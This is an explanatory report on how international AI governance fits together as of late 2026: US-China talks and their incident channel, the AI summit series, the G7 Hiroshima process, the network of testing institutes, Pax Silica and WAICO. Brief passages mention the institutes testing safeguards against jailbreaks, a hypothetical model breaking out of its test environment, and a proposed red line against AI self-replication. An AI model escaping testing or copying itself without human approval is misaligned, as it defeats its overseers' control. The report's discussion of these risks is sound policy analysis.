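# Coordinating international AI governance: bilateral talks, coalitions and global forums under one coordinating body

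## What international AI forums exist, and why is it hard to keep them consistent?

International AI governance is the work governments do together on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. It includes joint statements and testing, information sharing and a few formal agreements. Much of it concerns advanced AI, also called frontier AI, which means systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Companies in a handful of countries build these systems and people almost everywhere use them, so no government can manage the consequences alone.

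Governments have never settled on a single forum for coordinating AI governance. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that a UN advisory body found "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" in 2024 but no comprehensive global framework to coordinate them. It also cites a survey that had mapped 47 proposals for new AI institutions by 2023. The existing forums form what international relations scholars call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue with none ranked above the others.

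### The three tracks

A track here means one line of international talks with its own members.

A bilateral track consists of talks between two governments, above all the United States and China. In September 2026, for example, the two agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Other governments have no seat in such talks and take on no duties because of them.

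A coalition forum brings together states selected by capability, shared values, region or the host's invitation. Scholars also call such forums "minilaterals" or "clubs". The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies whose meetings the European Union also attends, is one example.

A universal forum is open to every state on formally equal terms. The main example is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum where all 193 UN member states sat at the same table. *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), a news agency report published by La Télé, put attendance at several thousand people from more than 170 countries. The figures most likely differ because all 193 states could take part but some did not attend.

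The word "multilateral" can describe both coalitions and universal forums. Under the classic definition, which Natorski takes from the political scientist John Ruggie, it covers any three or more states that coordinate under general principles, so the G7 would qualify. In a stricter usage, it applies only to inclusive dialogue, as opposed to minilateral groups and coalitions of the willing.

The terms "Track 1" and "Track 2" cause worse confusion because they have two unrelated meanings. Diplomats use "Track 1" for official talks between governments and "Track 2" for informal meetings of academics, former officials and civil society leaders. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, uses the terms this way. A 2025 proposal from Oxford Martin researchers for reforming the AI summits instead uses them for two groups of governments, with the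 leading AI countries in Track 1 and a wider circle in Track 2. Below, "core tier" and "open tier" therefore refer to the Oxford proposal's Track 1 and Track 2, and "unofficial dialogue" refers to meetings of experts who do not represent their governments.

### Declarations, voluntary commitments and treaties

Forums also differ in what their members sign. A declaration, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration from the first AI summit, states shared views or intentions but creates no legal duty.

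A voluntary commitment is more specific than a declaration. The party making it promises to do a definite thing, often by a set date, and risks embarrassment but no legal penalty if it fails. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to red-team their models (test them by attacking them), to secure the files that contain the models, and to publish plans for severe risks before the next summit. After the deadline, a civil society tracker cited by ITU found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Outsiders could check this because the promises were specific, which would not be possible with a declaration that AI should be safe.

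A treaty binds states under international law once they have formally accepted it and it has entered into force. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a treaty. But a treaty can oblige its members to run an organisation together without restricting how any of them builds AI. Some experts convened by Tanner and colleagues saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments.

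Some understandings between leaders don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An interview provides no agreed text that other governments could hold either side to.

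### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park.
- April 2024: The American and British AI safety institutes agree to test advanced models together, which ITU calls the first formal partnership of its kind.
- May 2024: South Korea hosts the second summit. American and Chinese officials also hold a dialogue on AI, the last official one for more than two years by the count of Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.
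- November 2024: The American and Chinese presidents agree that humans, not AI, will control the launch of nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: France hosts the third summit, in Paris.
- July 2025: China's premier, Li Qiang, proposes WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
- December 2025: The United States launches Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths.
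- February 2026: India hosts the fourth summit, in New Delhi.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing, agree to start an official dialogue on AI.
- June and July 2026: The G7, Pax Silica, the UN Global Dialogue and the Shanghai conference all meet within five weeks.
- September 2026: American and Chinese officials hold their first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later the two governments announce the incident channel.
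- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, for the third time in the year. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected a fourth meeting at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in December.

The summits that began at Bletchley have no fixed name, and each host can move the series towards its own interests. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France called its own the AI Action Summit, and the next is the Geneva AI Summit 2027. The Swiss government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for Geneva and put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the summit's aims, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

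The table shows the main forums as of early December 2026. Most details come from Tanner and colleagues, but those on WAICO come from Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

| Forum | Track | Members | Legal form | Main task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue | Bilateral | Two governments | Statements by each side | Discuss AI risks and benefits; handle incidents | Incident channel agreed in September 2026 |
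| AI summit series | Coalition | States and companies that the host invites | Declarations and voluntary commitments | Varies with the host | Next in Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 |
| G7 | Coalition | Seven advanced economies, with the EU | Declarations | Common positions; in 2026 on child safety, supply chains and incident sharing | Met in Évian, June 2026 |
| Pax Silica | Coalition | 24 signatories, led by the US | Non-binding declaration | Secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths | Second summit held in June 2026 |
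| WAICO | Coalition, with universal ambitions | 29 founding members, including China and Russia | Treaty | Promote AI cooperation and global governance | Agreement signed in July 2026; based in Shanghai |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Universal | All 193 UN member states | General Assembly resolution | Discussion among governments and other groups | Second session in New York, May 2027 |
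| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Expert body serving the universal track | 40 experts from all UN regions | General Assembly mandate | Yearly report on the evidence, without policy advice | First report presented in July 2026 |

WAICO is the hardest forum to classify. It has 29 members, none of them Western and few of them African, so it is for now a coalition rather than a global forum. However, Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents it as global, and Xi described it as an answer to the call of the Global South.

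### Four meetings in the summer of 2026

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They hosted executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies for lunch, and adopted nine declarations, including one calling for a safer digital space for children. The G7 already had its own AI instrument, the Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers report on how they manage risk. Ministers had updated its reporting framework in May, but the leaders' texts in June did not refer to it.

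Eight days after Évian, the US State Department opened the Pax Silica summit on economic security in Washington. Ten new partners joined, including Germany, the Netherlands, the EU and Kazakhstan. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

The UN Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its themes included the uses of AI, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. The United States took part at working level, and an adviser from the White House science office spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

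On 16 July, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had opened the Geneva meeting ten days earlier, attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

The United States belongs to the G7 and leads Pax Silica. China belongs to neither, and the United States did not join the Chinese-led WAICO. Of these bodies, only the UN Dialogue includes both countries. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later. Joining both is sensible for a government that wants access to American and Chinese technology, but its foreign ministry now has two sets of partners whose plans nobody has checked against each other.

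### What "incoherence" means

People who complain that these forums are incoherent may have any of three problems in mind.

Duplicated work is the easiest problem to find. The UN Dialogue took place in Geneva in the same week as the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society, both of which the ITU organises with other UN agencies. The G7 leaders issued their call on child safety in June, and in July Guterres proposed a separate AI Child Safety Pledge. A small foreign ministry has to find staff for all of this or miss some of it. Some duplication is useful, though, because two independent assessments that agree persuade more people than one. The UN panel's report and the older International AI Safety Report cover many of the same risks, including job losses and biological threats. Participants in a closed dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, hosted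 on 23 July said that overlap had brought the forums' views of risk closer together.

Contradictory rules are rarer than the complaints suggest, because rules contradict each other only when obeying one means breaking another, and most of these forums produce no binding rules. A company can comply with both the EU's binding AI Act and a US executive order of June 2026 that asks developers for voluntary access to models before release. Mismatched definitions are a more immediate risk. If one authority counts an event as an AI incident and another does not, nobody can combine or compare their reports, a concern that participants in the Brookings dialogue raised about incident reporting. Kazakhstan could face a real contradiction if Pax Silica extends its planned checks on the origin of chips beyond a pilot in Panama and WAICO requires its members to share technology, but neither has happened.

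Gaps are issues that no forum covers, or countries that no effective forum includes. They are the failure most likely to go unnoticed, because no meeting has the missing item on its agenda. The Brookings participants said that responding to incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, needs specific cooperation between the United States and China. The channel that the two governments announced in September may help, but it does not include third countries where such a model causes damage. On membership, Natorski writes that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant collaborations, which leaves many parts of the world with little AI governance.

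### What "under one coordinating body" could mean

A coordinating body is an office or institution that links bilateral talks, coalitions and global forums, whether or not it can issue binding decisions. Such bodies could have very different amounts of power. The weakest might be a few staff who keep a shared calendar, which might have spread out the meetings that week in Geneva. With a little more scope, the same staff could pass documents between forums and maintain common definitions, starting with what counts as an incident. They could also keep a public record of what each government has promised and report on who has kept their promises. A stronger body could address gaps by proposing which forum should take up which issue. The strongest would have authority over the other institutions and could settle conflicts between their rules.

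Closer coordination requires governments to give up more. Hosts could agree on a shared calendar through goodwill alone, but giving one body authority over other forums would require a treaty, and the states with the most to lose would have to join it. Natorski finds that even where companies and civil society take part, states keep the decisive say over agendas, negotiation and implementation. The current American position makes such a treaty even less likely. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's and Xi's opposing views on 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

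One speaker at the Brookings dialogue thought the UN could most plausibly act like an orchestra's conductor, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. The UN would then have influence over what the forums do together but no power to compel any of them. It would also depend on the United States and China, and the participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless those two countries first cooperated on particular issues.

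## What can talks between the United States and China settle?

According to the UN scientific panel's 2026 report, about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15% is in China. Developers need such machines to train the most capable models, so a rule that both countries enforced would apply nearly everywhere anyone could train one.

These shares count computers by location, not by who uses them. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which is why the US Commerce Department's new chip restrictions of November 2026 extend to overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported. China's models also spread more widely than its 15% share suggests. Almost all of them are open source and free to download, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Still, a five-to-one gap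 makes any bargain over computing power awkward, because a freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead and equal ceilings would remove most of it.

### The official channel since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because the conversation drifted from AI risks towards politics and trade. The two governments did not hold a second session while Joe Biden was president.

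Biden and Xi Jinping did agree when they met in Lima that November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government made its policy conditional on the other's. As MacCarthy and Schonander describe it, diplomats negotiated when and where to announce the policy, and each government had its own reasons for the restraint. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both militaries remain free to use AI in the warning systems that inform it.

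The talks resumed because of Claude Mythos, a model built by the American developer Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems. That group has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

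Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing the following month to start an official dialogue, but their governments described it differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. The agenda and delegations were still undecided.

In July, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the talks would take place in September (AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*, 2026). Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said Beijing was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). According to rumours, Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, might represent China.

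Economic officials ended up leading the talks. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. The agenda covered AI, rare earths and a trade truce that was about to expire, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

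Beijing accepted within the week. After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference may be cosmetic, but it is a poor start for a channel that needs both sides to define "incident" the same way.

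The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the Associated Press noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. Public statements also do not say who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a model broke out of its test environment but did no damage outside the company, one government might report it at once while the other might not consider it reportable.

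In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The governments had promised a session of the dialogue for November, but neither Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Chinese one mentions it.

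Bessent's main news from Shenzhen was the understanding on military AI, which he described in more than one way. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Armed drones that chose their own targets after a commander launched an operation would break the first rule but not the second. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

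### Should the talks aim for limits on AI development?

In passages that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, proposes agreements that would probably put "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". The general case for such limits comes from arms control. A government that expects its rival to race ahead will not slow down alone, even if it thinks the pace is dangerous. A mutual limit removes the fear of falling behind, provided that each side can check what the other is doing.

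MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to meet often to compare how they test models and reduce risks, not to negotiate. The experts would start with three risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander take up a suggestion from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that the two countries act in "parallel", each taking precautions for its own reasons without waiting for a concession. They would consider red lines or restrictions on releasing models only after a long period of building trust.

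There is a good argument for keeping safety measures out of a bargain. Once a government treats a safety measure as a concession, it has a reason to withhold the measure until the other side offers something in return.

But parallel action works only for things each country would be willing to do anyway. Testing an American model for help with biological weapons protects Americans whether or not China tests its own models, so no deal is necessary, though learning how the other side runs its tests makes the work easier. The 2024 nuclear statement was also parallel action of this kind. A developer that delays a powerful model, however, falls behind unless its rivals delay too. If safety turns out to require a slowdown, exchanging best practices will not produce one, but McGuire's approach could, at least in principle.

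But neither government is offering such a deal. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews reported. Bessent has called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xi speaks more favourably of safety, but the Chinese account of Shenzhen contains no offer to restrict Chinese development.

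The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a middle option, a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. In July MacCarthy and Schonander thought even this was unrealistic for the next phase. By the end of September the two governments had agreed on part of it, a channel for warnings, but not on the red lines.

A warning line is more useful if the people at each end already know each other, because an official who receives an alert has to decide quickly whether it is honest, complete and meant as a warning or as a threat. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue for regular contact before any emergency. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, is an American non-profit that also works on crisis communications between nuclear powers.

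Both camps want the safety dialogue to leave out export controls on chips, even though McGuire wants tighter controls on China. MacCarthy and Schonander would also rule out pressing China to give up open-source models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies and because Washington encourages American developers to release such models too. They would prefer joint research on how to keep safeguards working after a user has downloaded a model, which nobody yet knows how to do.

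Excluding chips and the release of models makes the talks easier to hold, but these are two of the main things that a limit on advanced AI would have to control. Talks that leave them out can still reduce risk by producing warnings and better tests, but they would struggle to produce a serious limit.

### Why the two governments find it hard to talk

The officials who understand AI models can seldom commit a government. The 2024 Geneva talks paired American experts with Chinese political officials. In 2026 the problem is closer to a lack of technical expertise, since a treasury secretary and a vice premier can make deals but do not specialize in testing models. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation combine senior officials with specialists from the relevant agencies. Without the specialists, the two sides could agree to exchange testing methods but have nobody present who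 could explain them.

The two bureaucracies also divide the work differently. In Washington, the Treasury speaks for the dialogue, while the Commerce Department controls chip exports, and Bessent has publicly differed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about those controls. In Beijing, the foreign ministry described the planned dialogue in May and July, but the commerce ministry announced the first session in September, according to Global Times. An American expert with an urgent question about a Chinese model could not tell from these announcements which office to call.

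Attaching AI to the trade talks means that senior people discuss it often, but it also makes the AI dialogue depend on how trade is going. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, and whether it lasts now appears to depend on their meeting at the G20 in Miami in mid-December. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the chip restrictions. The meeting went ahead, so the dialogue can survive some friction, but it has not yet had to survive a breakdown in the trade talks.

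The hardest obstacle is that sharing safety knowledge can reveal capabilities. Suppose American officials explain how they check whether a model can find unknown flaws in software. The difficulty of the test gives a rough idea of what American models can do, and a Chinese laboratory could train its own model to pass it. Sharing the results would reveal more. Even a warning through the incident channel shows the rival that some model has done something dangerous, and perhaps how.

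Former American officials count insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities as a reason to talk, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials can make the same calculation about the United States, and each side then has a reason to send people who listen well and say little. The two governments can most safely begin with information that reveals little, such as what counts as an incident, what an alert should contain and who receives it. General testing procedures are the next safest. Detailed test results and descriptions of specific safeguards carry the most risk, because they show an attacker where to look for weaknesses.

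### What unofficial dialogue adds

Unofficial participants can meet when officials will not, and they can try out ideas that no official could propose. In March 2024, two months before the Geneva meeting, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed several red lines, one of which was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. Such statements are weak because they commit no government to anything, but for the same reason they are useful to officials. An official in either capital could study the wording, object to it or borrow it without making an offer to the other side.

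Unofficial contact still depends on politics. In July 2026, Chinese AI companies declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress. The delegation had arrived while Washington was accusing another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of improperly using Anthropic's models. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that observers saw the refusal as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. If companies stay away, the meetings will lack the people who know most about the models.

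Those people also have the most to give away. A researcher answering a friendly technical question may describe an unpublished method without noticing, whereas a diplomat works from cleared talking points. Requests for access raise the same problem more openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Chinese institutions could have used the model to defend their systems, as MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge, but a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Organisers can reduce the risk by keeping to published research and invented scenarios, but participants then learn less about the newest systems.

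### What two governments cannot settle for everyone else

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind developers in other countries, who have the remaining tenth of the computing power and can build on any open model they have downloaded. Neither government can recall such a model after its release. The two governments also do not fully control what information they can exchange. American developers decide whether to give Washington early access to their models, so officials may know only what the companies choose to show them about unreleased models.

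The United States and China also cannot speak for the countries that their decisions affect. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from public use altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but kept the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. Governments and companies abroad had to adjust to each change without having a say in it. A joint US-Chinese decision could affect many more people in the same way.

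Other countries might still accept rules first agreed between the United States and China, much as the two countries' 2014 climate announcement helped prepare a global agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the dialogue growing into a wider network of specialised officials that would have no regulatory powers. China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in November 2024 to share research and testing methods, and which might otherwise seem the obvious place to start.

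The most immediate gap is in sharing information with other countries. If a Chinese open-source model disrupted a power grid in Brazil, China might warn the United States through the new channel, but neither government has said whether anyone would then tell Brazil.

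## What have coalitions of selected countries achieved?

Governments outside the American-Chinese talks have had more influence in coalitions, where a host or a founding group decides who takes part. The main coalitions since 2023 have been the AI summits, the G7's Hiroshima process, a network of government testing institutes, Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The summits and the Hiroshima process obtained promises from companies, and the institutes ran joint tests. Pax Silica and WAICO are newer and have so far produced mostly signatures and plans.

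### The AI summits

Each summit's host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. Britain kept the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, small and limited it to the risks of advanced AI. Twenty-eight countries, including Britain, and the EU took part, along with leading developers and researchers. Some British politicians objected to inviting China, but it attended and signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States.

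The Bletchley declaration did not commit its signatories to anything specific, but two other results lasted. Governments at Bletchley backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain and the United States also set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) counts both among the early summits' achievements.

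South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024, with Britain as co-host. They kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. The sixteen developers that made the Seoul commitments came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, and one was Chinese. They promised to publish safety plans by the Paris summit of February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within about a week of that deadline.

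Velasco and colleagues add that the summits strengthened safety teams inside AI companies and gave the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI something to build on. They consulted organisers of the earlier summits, who had reason to judge their own work favourably, so the claim about safety teams is weaker evidence than the publication dates.

Governments made less progress on their own commitment. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become unacceptably severe, and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. China attended but did not sign. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it.

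France invited about 90 countries to its summit and widened the agenda, with separate strands on matters such as culture and the future of work. Before the summit, Velasco and colleagues warned that so wide a scope could bring in many more technology companies and entangle the summit series in disputes like those over social media. France did launch Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with $400 million in initial pledges.

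About sixty governments and organisations, including China and India, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. France would have struggled to satisfy both governments, because more detail on governance might have pleased Britain but further annoyed the United States.

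India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It focused mainly on access to AI, economic development and the needs of poorer countries. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. Several developers also promised to test their models in more languages and to publish anonymised statistics on how people use them. Both promises are useful, but neither restricts what a developer may build or release.

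Within three years the summits' focus had moved from catastrophic risk to economic development, and Switzerland can change it again when it hosts in Geneva in June 2027. Velasco and colleagues note that the series depends on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and win commitments, and that later hosts may know less about advanced AI than Britain did. They propose a redesign with a small core staff that would serve several hosts in turn. Without such a staff, the follow-up on the Seoul commitments came from a civil society tracker.

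### The G7 Hiroshima process

The G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when Japan held the presidency. The group's membership had been settled decades earlier, so they did not have to negotiate who would take part. By the end of October, they had agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Developers who follow the code test for risks before and after release, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. Japan later formed a Friends Group of about fifty countries that support the principles, although most of these countries had no part in writing them.

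To help outsiders see who followed the code, the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies with a large permanent staff in Paris, to run a reporting framework, which opened in February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire about their own practices, including how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, submitted the first reports that April.

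Because the questions are the same for every company, readers can see which ones bring in outside testers. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and developers face no penalty for ignoring the questionnaire. The questions are also mostly about procedure, so a company can describe its testing at length without saying what the tests found.

Participants in the Brookings dialogue of July 2026 had a similar complaint about developers in general. They said outsiders could see little of how laboratories manage risk internally beyond published safety plans and model cards, which describe a model at release. Tanner and colleagues report a suggestion that developers publish some information and give the more sensitive part only to official institutions and evaluators. The Hiroshima framework has no such confidential part, so companies have an incentive to leave out anything they don't want competitors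 or journalists to read.

According to Tanner and colleagues, the May 2026 update of the framework draws on additional data sources, and governments are encouraging use of the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. Wider use of that classification would ease the problem of mismatched definitions.

At Évian in June, the leaders did not mention the process. It still stands, but a company's safety staff will find it harder to justify spending weeks on a voluntary questionnaire. Child safety fared better that month. Participants in the Brookings dialogue counted shared principles on the risks of generative AI to minors and a G7 initiative on open-source AI among the summer's successes.

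### The network of AI safety institutes

If two of the testing institutes created around the Bletchley summit tested the same model and got different results, developers could choose the result they preferred. In November 2024 the United States brought together a network of ten members in San Francisco to work on common methods. The members are governments with a testing institute or a similar office: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. At the launch, governments and foundations also announced about $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

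In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that anyone can download. They measured its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. This matters because a government that wants to set a safety threshold needs to know whether a score reflects the model or the laboratory that ran the test.

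Singapore led a second exercise to test whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts were requests for help with violent and non-violent crime, attempts to extract private or copyrighted material, and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke each language checked them. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The checkers found mistakes in the automatic grading, so an institute that relied on it alone would misjudge how safe a model was.

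A third exercise, published in July 2025, examined AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The institutes again concentrated on testing methods. For example, an agent's success can depend on how many attempts the tester allows, so two laboratories with different limits may disagree about whether the same agent is dangerous.

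In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name fits the group's work, which has mostly been about measurement, but it also makes it easier for a government to remain a member without saying it is worried about AI.

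The network's main weakness is its limited access to unreleased models. The first two exercises used models that people could already download, so even an alarming result would have come too late to affect their release. Access before release depends on separate agreements between governments and developers. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements give the other network members no right to see the models.

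Even CAISI's position is uncertain. The executive order of June 2026 on voluntary access to models put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the new arrangement will connect to CAISI's tests. CAISI, the network's American member, may therefore not be the first US office to get access to the most capable models.

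China has never been a member of the network. Its researchers and companies have their own safety association, and in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy launched a separate initiative to pool testing resources internationally, Tanner and colleagues report. Network members can still download China's open models and test them without Chinese help, which limits what they lose from China's absence. But they cannot see how Chinese evaluators test models before release, and the two groups may produce scores that can't be compared. Three friendly institutes had that problem in the first joint exercise, even though they used the same model.

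### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is about the supply chains behind AI: critical minerals, chips, factories, energy and shipping. The United States chooses partners that can contribute to those supply chains or that have close ties to Washington. Kazakhstan, for example, has minerals, and the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs it, has said he wants "tangible projects". Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) lists three that he named in June: a $50 million package for an AI system to handle cargo in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. The Panama system would check shipping records and customs declarations so that officials could let trusted cargo through and inspect the rest.

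The funding is less well documented than the projects. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times examined public records for *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) but could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The public listing for the cargo project showed an estimated total of $0, although the department described a commitment of up to $50 million. As of mid-November, the outlet could not confirm that anyone had received the award. It is a small publication, and it notes that failing to find an award does not prove that none exists.

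On 15 November the United States and nine partners, fewer than half of the 24 signatories, agreed on the San Francisco Declaration. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and the protection of technology. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, described the aim of the last as combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The working groups would give the coalition its first regular means of follow-up, but the governments did not decide how to carry out the commitments or report on them.

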